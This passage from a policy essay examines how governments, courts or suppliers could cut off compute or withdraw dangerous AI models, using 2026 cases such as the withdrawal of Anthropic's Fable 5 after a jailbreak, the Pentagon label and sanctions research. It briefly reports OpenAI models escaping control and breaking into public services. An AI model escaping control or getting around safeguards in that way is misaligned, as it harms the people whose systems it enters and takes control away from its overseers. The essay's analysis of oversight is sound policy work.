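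The draft would restrict exports of an AI model's core technology if the model was trained on data that China considers sensitive and either has at least two trillion weights or ranks among the world's ten best. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Kimi K3 meets the size threshold, but its weights are already public.

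The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent criminals and other groups from misusing it, for instance to attack infrastructure. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society, in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), saw the draft as another tool for controlling strategic exports and a sign of how fragile the truce was. The ministry's explanation and Cutler's could both be true. The draft came a month before Washington's rule on rented chips, so it cannot have been retaliation for that rule. If Beijing adopts it, officials could legally stop some Chinese developers from sending model weights abroad, which American chip controls can't do.

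### The response to the November 2026 rule

China's commerce ministry objected to the American rule on rented chips the day after its release. It said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. According to The Business Times, the rule had put at risk a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. American officials were already complaining that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

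Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They agreed to draw up a plan for a more stable relationship, but China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes. The rule stayed in force, and five days after the meeting China extended its suspension of the minerals ban by two months. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing needs to prevent further export controls and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. Reimposing controls on rare earths would end the truce.

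This restraint suggests that China's retaliation for a chip restriction is neither automatic nor immediate. Retaliation also depends on whom the restriction targets. If Washington cut off Moonshot, Beijing would probably treat this as part of the same dispute, however dangerous K3 or its successor was. Cutting off an American developer would give China no comparable grievance.

The suspension runs only until 27 January, and the wider truce expires on 10 January. On 25 November Washington also announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If China brings back the minerals ban in January, it will be hard to tell whether China is responding to the chip rule or the tariff.

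## Who should be able to order a cut-off

Cutting off an American developer would probably not provoke Beijing, but whoever can order it might use it against a company they dislike. Some critics accept that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous model, but expect officials to misuse the power if they can act on their own judgement. Three events in 2026, all involving Anthropic, are relevant to this concern. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, based on evidence the department did not publish. Two courts took six to seven months to rule on the Pentagon's sanctions against Anthropic, and they disagreed. Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, said he could take back the data centre he rents to it.

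### Objections to a discretionary power

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. But it calls the June order against Anthropic arbitrary, because officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous to release.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, say it is dangerously unclear who would trigger the kill switches that lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified. Representative Ted Lieu, quoted by Reason, says his AI Kill Switch Act gives the government "the clear authority and process" to act. The bill names the official in charge and lists the incidents that qualify. But it leaves largely open what an order may shut off, which would depend on later rules and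 on how the word "proportionate" is interpreted.

An Atlantic Council analysis recommends that Congress limit the power to order a cut-off in advance. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how serious a flaw must be and how a company can appeal. CAISI, which already tests models, would do the safety reviews, and BIS could restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. An emergency order would require evidence of broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. A proposal in War on the Rocks would also put the burden of proof on the government and require independent validation of its findings.

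Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global (2026) reports. An official with discretion can respond to a danger that nobody thought to put in the criteria. The Atlantic Council's requirement of ongoing harm would also stop officials from acting on a test that reveals a serious danger before anyone gets hurt.

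The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access concentrates control over AI in a few companies and agencies, and that officials can use restrictions to discipline a company that won't cooperate. It recommends putting the money and effort into repairing vulnerable software instead, because open-weight models will soon have the same abilities. The government replies that a restriction gives time for such repairs. One official told Axios that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, so much of the disagreement is about how long restrictions should last.

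Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute goes further and opposes any federal kill switch. He told Reason that it would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", especially over a technology people use to communicate, and that it raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. Congress considered an emergency switch for the internet in 2010 and dropped the idea, partly for this reason. Thierer also doubts that officials could act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack.

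Rep. Ted Lieu cites an incident that happened without such a power. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), his office says the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four public services. This is good evidence that a developer may fail to stop its own model, but weaker evidence for letting federal officials order a shutdown, because they can't do so until somebody notices the problem.

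### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 withdrew two models and did not restrict compute, but it is the clearest example of American officials using a discretionary power against a developer on grounds of danger.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Amazon's researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's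 findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient.

At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. The company argued that the jailbreak was minor. Officials threatened civil and criminal penalties in the formal letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

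The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even inside the United States. It relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

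The two sides disagree about almost everything that led to the letter. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted reluctantly. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tested the one attack Fable 5 had demonstrated for the researchers, and that every other model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order could not keep that ability from anyone, since Kimi is Chinese and the American alternatives stayed on sale.

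The legal basis was also doubtful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority plausible but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, is more sceptical. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet restricted foreigners from everywhere. Users also receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order.

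On 26 June the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic says it also promised officials earlier access to its models and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Because the two sides negotiated in private, the next developer can learn little from the result.

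The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June and published its weights three days later (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai cannot have built the model in response to an order issued the day before, but it may have chosen the date to take advantage of Anthropic's troubles. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* suggests that it did, noting that developers rarely release a model on a Saturday. Whatever the motive, the release gave people who had lost Fable 5 an alternative that no American order could withdraw.

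GLM-5.2 was not a full replacement. On a test of business documents described in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Fable 5 scored 1,587 Elo points and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 86 per cent of the time. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs. In the British and American government tests, however, its hacking ability was about four months behind that of the leading American models.

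The order's main technical result was a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic might have built it without taking the model offline. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that, a few weeks before the order, the government had asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. The government can reply that Anthropic refused the milder request this time, and that the threat of a longer ban led Anthropic to make its promises about future models.

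The order cut off all users, including people who were using the models to defend computer systems. Security experts complained in an open letter, quoted by IAPP, that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". It may have prevented an attack in those 19 days, but the government has not publicly argued that it did. Judging by the terms, which concern Anthropic's conduct, the government also did not keep the models offline until its own defences were stronger.

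It is harder to say whether the order was a misuse of power, because without a published finding, outsiders can't tell whether it was a hasty safety measure or a punishment. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. On the other hand, the complaint came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little reason to harm it, and the White House later restricted OpenAI's models too. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

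### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to The New Republic's *Who’s Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?*

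That wording, read literally, threatened Anthropic's access to computing power. Amazon and Google rent machines to Anthropic and also sell cloud services to the military, so they would have had to drop one of them as a customer. Nvidia might have faced the same choice. So Hegseth could have cut off a leading developer without mentioning chips or finding that any model was dangerous.

The formal decisions of 3 March were narrower. They kept Anthropic's products out of the supply chain for Pentagon contracts, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. A contractor could no longer count on using Anthropic's models in its military work, but the restriction did not cover selling compute to Anthropic, which Amazon was still doing in June.

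Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first law and called it "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The judge permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing that designation.

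On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other exclusion of Anthropic, made under FASCSA. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while FASCSA covers a risk from "any person". The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped legally required steps before the decision, but considered the error harmless. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI. The California judge had concluded the opposite from the same facts.

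Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this request on 18 November. For now, the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under the second law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let officials use the law against other American suppliers whose limits on a technology conflict with how the government wants to use it.

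The label gives critics of discretionary power better evidence than the June order does, because a court has found that the label was retaliatory. The Pentagon used it in March to penalise Anthropic for restricting its models too much, three months before the Commerce Department penalised the company for restricting one too little.

### The Colossus lease

A supplier can threaten a cut-off without government involvement. On 6 May 2026 Musk's company SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 220,000 Nvidia chips, roughly seven times the number needed for the 10²⁶-operation training run in the earlier example. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the press release did not mention this right and that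 it is unclear whether the contract does.

The terms SpaceX disclosed to investors are more ordinary. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II until May 2029, and either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. On 28 May, Musk instead described a 180-day lease, with a 90-day cancellation notice after that. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight".

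Under the disclosed terms, SpaceX can end the lease for any reason, or none, as long as it waits 90 days, so it does not need to show that Anthropic has harmed humanity. The right Musk described would matter only if it let SpaceX act faster, and a contract dispute could then depend on what "harm humanity" means.

If the 180 days began with the announcement, they ended on 2 November. Neither company appears to have announced a termination or an extension since. If SpaceX had given notice that day, Anthropic would keep the machines until 31 January 2027.

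Anthropic's main protection is the money SpaceX earns from the lease. The lease is worth $15 billion a year, or $3.75 billion a quarter, while SpaceX's whole AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. But SpaceX also develops Grok, which competes with Anthropic's models, and it had said from the start that it might take compute back in a shortage. In February Musk had called Anthropic "evil". If he reclaimed the chips on safety grounds, outsiders could not easily tell whether he was protecting the public or his own product.

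### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic is circulating a draft bill that would let only a judge of the federal district court in Washington suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The judge could act only if there were an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

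Independent evaluators from a Commerce Department register would look for such threats and report them within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. No other official or agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill would also override some state laws on AI safety.

Anthropic's version has the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, but that bill would let the Commerce Secretary act first and face a court later. Anthropic's version would give a developer a hearing before an independent judge, which would protect against the kind of order Anthropic received in June. It would also make a suspension much harder to obtain. Commerce could hardly have proved an imminent billion-dollar threat from a jailbreak that exposed abilities already available in other models, and it could not have used export controls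 instead, so Fable 5 would probably have stayed online.

Anthropic's own bill would regulate it, so the company has an obvious interest in a high threshold and in national rules that replace stricter state ones. Some people instead suspect, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June, that it wants strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford. These suspicions don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a reason for Congress to get the thresholds from someone else.

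The high threshold might be a problem in cases like the Hugging Face hack. The models had escaped OpenAI's control, but they had not killed anyone or caused anything like $1 billion in damage, so Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that they were about to. With a new kind of incident, the evidence for that may come too late.

### Government, court or supplier

| Who decides | Speed | Evidence | Appeal | Conflict of interest |
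|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Nine hours from the first call to withdrawal in June | Can use secret intelligence, but may publish nothing | Usually to a court, after the order takes effect | Officials may be in a dispute with the developer or depend on its models |
| Court | Six to seven months for the rulings on the Pentagon label; a temporary order can take a day | Hears both sides, but may defer to the government on security | To a higher court | Smallest, since judges neither buy nor sell AI |
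| Supplier | Minutes technically; 90 days under the disclosed Colossus terms | Sees how much compute a customer uses, but not what for | A lawsuit over the contract | May be the developer's competitor, investor or both |

Suppliers are the worst placed to decide. They can act fastest, but they may gain from stopping a customer's model, and they know little about what it can do unless they test it, as Amazon did. They are more useful for reporting problems and carrying out cut-offs that others order.

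A judge is the most independent option, but a court order is a strong safeguard only if the judge examines the request closely. According to Steptoe, the appeals court in the Pentagon case required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. If judges treated Commerce's requests the same way, Anthropic's bill would add a step but little protection. The bill would need to say how strong the evidence must be and let an independent expert examine the evidence.

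A workable compromise is to let the government act without a judge's approval for a few days, on a written finding, and require it to persuade a judge if it wants to continue. The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit would be too long, because Commerce lifted the June order after 18 days, before a judge would have had to review it. A compute cut-off should get a hearing sooner than an order to withdraw a model, because it also stops research and services unrelated to the danger.

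Such a rule would not stop private suppliers from cutting off a developer. Anthropic's draft, as reported, limits only the government, so SpaceX could still end the Colossus lease without asking a judge. A developer that wants protection from its supplier would have to negotiate a longer notice period or keep enough computing capacity elsewhere.

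## When a cut-off works

A developer with spare computing capacity elsewhere is harder to cut off, no matter who gives the order. The economics of coercion explains why and, together with research on sanctions, suggests six conditions for a cut-off to succeed. An American developer that runs on rented machines and keeps its weights private comes closest to meeting them. Chinese developers meet fewer, and a model whose weights are already public meets almost none.

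### Where a supplier's leverage comes from

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, describe a powerful country that threatens to withhold supplies from foreign companies and governments over which it has no legal authority. The target complies only if obeying costs it no more than losing the supplies would:

cost of the demand ≤ value of business with the supplies − value of business without them

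The supplier's leverage is the difference between what a developer would earn with its usual chips and what it would earn with the best replacement it can find. Suppose those amounts are $10 billion and $4 billion a year. The developer will accept a demand that costs it up to $6 billion a year. If a better replacement would let it earn $9 billion, that limit falls to $1 billion, even though the supplier's own chips are as good as ever.

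A supplier's threat is therefore most effective when many businesses use the input, value it highly and have no good substitute. AI chips fit this description. Clayton and colleagues add that threats work better in combination. A cloud company acting alone can withdraw only its own machines, and the developer may be able to rent others from a competitor. A government that can also cut off supplies from the competitors and the chipmaker puts most of the developer's business at risk.

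Leverage also grows faster than market share, as the same economists explain in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). A standard formula for models of this type shows how. Let s be the supplier's share of what a buyer spends on compute, and let σ measure how easily buyers switch. If σ is 2, a supplier that raises its relative price by 1 per cent sells about 2 per cent less relative to its competitors. When the supplier withdraws, the buyer's cost of getting the same useful compute is multiplied by

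(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

| Supplier's share | Cost multiplied by, if switching is hard (σ = 2) | Cost multiplied by, if switching is easy (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1 |

Where switching suppliers is hard, one with 95 per cent of the market can do three times as much damage as one with 85 per cent. Clayton and colleagues point out that the extra 10 per cent held by other suppliers can be enough for a medium-sized country to hold out. Huawei's output, for example, is tiny beside Nvidia's but on paper enough for many very large training runs.

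The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as anyone wants at today's prices. In a chip shortage they can't, so the first months of a cut-off would hurt more than the table suggests. Later the damage should shrink as other suppliers expand and developers adapt their software.

The inequality also explains why a target that expects coercion prepares to do without the supplier. The easier that becomes, the less the supplier can demand. In the simplest version of the theory, which concerns financial services, every country subsidises its own alternative and restricts the foreign one until it no longer uses it. All of them end up worse off than if nobody had tried coercion. Real countries seldom go that far, but Beijing is moving in that direction by rationing Nvidia chips while supporting Huawei.

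A supplier can slow this process by credibly limiting its own use of threats, because customers then have less reason to leave. A government therefore has a selfish reason to accept published criteria and review by a judge. If developers believe officials will use a cut-off only against a proven danger, fewer will spend money on ways to escape a cut-off.

However, this theory is about threats, so it does not fully cover dangerous models. A cut-off may be meant simply to take away a developer's means of training or running a model, whether or not the developer agrees to anything. The developer's profits then hardly matter, because it could lose billions and still have enough chips to finish training the model.

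### What research on sanctions finds

In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer, an economist at the Peterson Institute, counts about a third of 224 episodes of economic sanctions over a century as successes. His standard is lenient, requiring only that the sanctioning country achieved at least part of its aim and that the sanctions contributed substantially. Sanctions with modest aims, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. Since 1970, sanctions meant to stop a military campaign, weaken an army or force some other major change have succeeded in 15 of 53 cases (28 per cent).

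By analogy, a developer should be more willing to postpone one training run or repair one safeguard than to give up building frontier models. Measures like the chip controls have a worse record than average. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, puts the success rate of most targeted and sectoral sanctions at about 20 per cent.

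Researchers disagree about whether allies make sanctions more effective. Hufbauer counts 10 successes in 19 cases where the United States imposed sanctions alone before 1970, and only 11 in 54 afterwards. But he also warns that large coalitions often water down their measures to reach agreement. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, tested 18 possible causes of success on 842 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions. They ran a regression for every possible combination of the 18, more than 262,000, to see which causes mattered whichever others they included. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were the only causes that passed at every stage, and merely having several countries on the same side did not.

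These findings are compatible if it matters more which countries join than how many. For AI chips, the few necessary partners include the Netherlands (for ASML), Taiwan (for TSMC), South Korea (for most high-bandwidth memory), and the countries with large data centres for hire. Adding another dozen governments without chip factories or data centres would prolong negotiations and contribute little to the cut-off.

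A believable promise to restore supply also matters. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, explains that a target which considers sanctions permanent has no reason to comply and invests in adaptation and evasion instead. In terms of the inequality, obeying then gains the target nothing, so the supplier's leverage is zero. Iacoviello's example is the US restrictions on chipmaking technology, which few people expect Washington to lift whatever China does. Washington has allowed sales of the H200, but in return for a fee, not for any change in how Chinese companies develop AI. Anthropic, by contrast, added a filter and promised officials earlier access, and got its models back 18 days after the June order.

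Successful episodes in this record lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5, so even the successes were far too slow for an emergency. The record also leaves out most cases in which a threat alone was enough. Iacoviello reports that the success rate rises above half when researchers include threats.

### Six conditions

The theory and the record together suggest that a cut-off will probably work if most of the following are true:

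1. Supply is concentrated. In 2011 and 2012 the United States and the European Union put pressure on Iran by blocking payments to its central bank instead of chasing its oil tankers. Tankers and buyers were numerous, but most of them depended on the same financial system.
2. The suppliers act together. The American embargo on Cuba failed to change its government partly because the Soviet Union replaced the lost trade. In the early 1980s, Washington's attempt to cancel existing contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline provoked a strong backlash from American companies and their European subsidiaries, as Hufbauer recalls.
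3. The suppliers can see who uses their product. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, weak enforcement and trade through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates kept Russian imports from collapsing. An exporter who sees only a buyer in Turkey may not know where the goods end up.
4. Substitution is slow. The sanctions on Russia between 2014 and 2022 grew step by step, which gave it time to rearrange its supply chains. Germany prepared even earlier. In the 1930s the mere possibility of League of Nations sanctions led it to pursue self-sufficiency, according to Iacoviello.
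5. The demand is clear and the target can meet it. The United States and Britain told Libya that sanctions would end if it handed over the suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, and that they were not asking for the end of Muammar Qaddafi's regime. Libya gave up the suspects for trial in the Netherlands.
6. The authority acts before the weights spread. The nearest parallel is nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the threat of sanctions persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop pursuing them, while decades of sanctions have not made North Korea give up its programme. Timing is only part of the explanation, since South Korea and Taiwan were also friendly countries that depended on the United States. The parallel also understates the problem, because nobody can copy a warhead by downloading a file.

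The importance of each condition depends on the case. A clear demand matters a great deal if the aim is to change a developer's behaviour, but much less if the aim is only to stop a machine. Concentrated supply helps little once the model's weights are public.

### How far the Chinese case carries over

China is a difficult target by almost every measure in the sanctions record. Hufbauer found that sanctions succeeded in 18 per cent of cases when relations had been hostile, compared with 46 per cent when they had been friendly. They succeeded in 27 per cent of cases against autocracies and 47 per cent against democracies. China also has its own subsidised chip industry and can retaliate by withholding minerals. An American company has none of these advantages and can't build a substitute for TSMC quickly enough to matter in an emergency.

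The theory of leverage is less necessary for a company under American law. Clayton and colleagues model foreign targets, which comply only when it is in their interest. A government can take a company on its own territory to court and, if necessary, send the police. Leverage becomes relevant again if the company can move its work abroad. But American law also protects the company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic spent half a year in the courts, and a judge could suspend a cut-off on the day it begins.

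Foreign companies are an intermediate case. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger ask when a powerful country should pressure companies and when it should pressure their government. Companies can be easier to sway because each considers only its own costs. When one European company drops Huawei's network equipment, for instance, it ignores the fact that the equipment becomes slightly less useful to the others, which a government would take into account. But a government can change the behaviour of companies that the powerful country can't pressure directly.

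That reasoning suggests that Washington would have more success with Moonshot than with Beijing. But the model assumes that the company's government stays passive, which the economists call a significant simplification. Beijing has already limited what Chinese companies may buy and has threatened countermeasures over the rental rule, so Moonshot would not decide alone.

The evidence from China on the effects of chip scarcity does apply to cut-offs over dangerous models. A developer short of chips, wherever it is based, trains its next model later, looks for more efficient methods and tries to rent chips through someone else. The delay formula applies equally to American and Chinese companies. But Washington's aim with the export controls is a lasting lead over China, and a six-month delay helps with that. If the aim is instead to end a specific danger, six months may be more than enough time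 to repair a safeguard but far too little to solve a problem that nobody yet understands.

### Five possible targets

| Condition | US developer renting compute | US developer owning data centres | Chinese developer renting abroad | Chinese developer on domestic chips | Open-weight model already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated supply | Yes, for training | Yes, for new chips only | Yes for chips, less so for data centres | Yes, but under Beijing's control | No |
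| Joint action | One US order could reach most providers | Few outsiders needed | Several governments needed | Beijing needed | Not practicable |
| Visible use | Amount yes, purpose no | Large sites yes, purpose no | Partly, since resellers can hide the customer | Large sites only | No |
| Slow substitution | Yes for training, no for a single copy | Yes | For some months | No, the switch has already happened | No |
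| A demand it can meet | Possible | Possible | None in the present rule | Only through Beijing | Nobody to address it to |
| Weights still private | Usually | Usually | Often not | Often not | No |
| Likely result | Stops a training run quickly | Stops known sites once someone can enter | Delays the next model | Limits growth slowly | Fails |

A cut-off is most promising against an American developer that rents its computing power. Its provider can disconnect it within minutes, and only a handful of other companies have enough chips for it to resume a large training run. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest using private set intersection to catch customers who divide a job among several providers. This technique lets two companies find the names that appear on both of their lists without revealing the others, so cloud companies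 could learn that a customer just below the reporting threshold is also a large customer elsewhere.

Yet a cut-off is also least necessary here, because the government can order the developer to stop, which would leave everything else on the same machines running. A cut-off would be most useful as a second step, if the developer refuses or has lost control of its system. That step still has no legal basis, since neither of the main bills in Congress would directly require cloud companies to end service.

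A developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider that could cut it off. Refusing it new chips would take a year or more to have much effect. Switching off its installed chips would work, and the developer could not easily replace or hide tens of thousands of them, but officials would need its cooperation or a court order. The political obstacle may be bigger. A government that uses the developer's model in war, as the Pentagon has used Grok, is unlikely to decide on technical grounds alone whether to order a shutdown. A cut-off should therefore work if the government wants it to, though more slowly than against a developer that rents its chips.

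A cut-off should temporarily delay a Chinese developer that rents computing power abroad. Moonshot's next major model could slip by six months or more, though by less if the company finds other machines in Europe. The American rule sets no specific condition on dangerous models that the company could meet to regain access. Washington could offer licences to developers that accept outside testing and keep the weights of their most dangerous models private, though Beijing might forbid companies to accept. Without such an offer, the rule may encourage Moonshot to keep publishing its weights so that others can run them on their own machines.

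The US government can do little to cut off a Chinese developer that uses domestic chips. Its controls on memory and chipmaking equipment still limit how many chips Huawei can make, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips suggests that switching to them is hard. Both are reasons to expect slower progress over several years, but only the Chinese government could interrupt a training run on chips already installed in China.

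A cut-off comes too late once an open-weight model has been released, because anyone with two suitable servers can keep running it. Time is better spent repairing the software that the model can attack.

### What agreement with China would add

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would most improve the chances of cutting off developers that use Chinese chips, because Beijing can give orders that Washington can't. It would also stop a developer cut off by one country from finding compute in the other, and it would remove the reason for retaliation. If both governments restrained their own companies, neither would have to fear that its restraint would give the other the lead.

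The two governments have made only a small start. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

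Even the incident channel might help. If a model running in a Chinese data centre attacked American systems, Washington could use it to ask Beijing to switch off the machines, and Beijing could explain that it had not ordered the attack. Washington would then want proof that the machines were off.

Inspectors can verify that a known site has shut down by checking that it is drawing no power, without learning anything about the developer's methods. It is much harder to let a site keep working while making sure that it trains nothing forbidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods need years of research. One of its more practical proposals is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside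 each group and very slow links between groups. The groups could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another check for known sites. An inspector's equipment would record a short, timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the building. The operator would later have to show that the work it declared accounts for that traffic. The inspector would not need to trust the operator's chips, but the method can't reveal an undeclared building.

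A cut-off is weakest against chips in undeclared buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into supervising known chips, following new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They judge the first two technically feasible, setting aside legal and political obstacles, because inspectors can shut a supervised site and only a few factories make the chips. The fewer chips a dangerous model needs, the harder it is to find them if they are hidden. According to a single analysis, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If that limit is right, a hidden site just below it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. One copy of Kimi K3 needs only two servers, which hold about a six-hundredth as many chips as the smallest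 site that satellites can reliably find.

Sales records help but leave gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner. A hundred thousand would be enough for ten of those ten-month training runs at once. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies, inspectors and access to company records should do better.

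Engineers could eventually build the checks into the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for such checks and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud billing records and rough measurements of electricity use are available now. Software that examines power and network use has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. A tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work, likewise rate shipment tracking and inspections as ready, but remote monitoring through the chip as far from ready.

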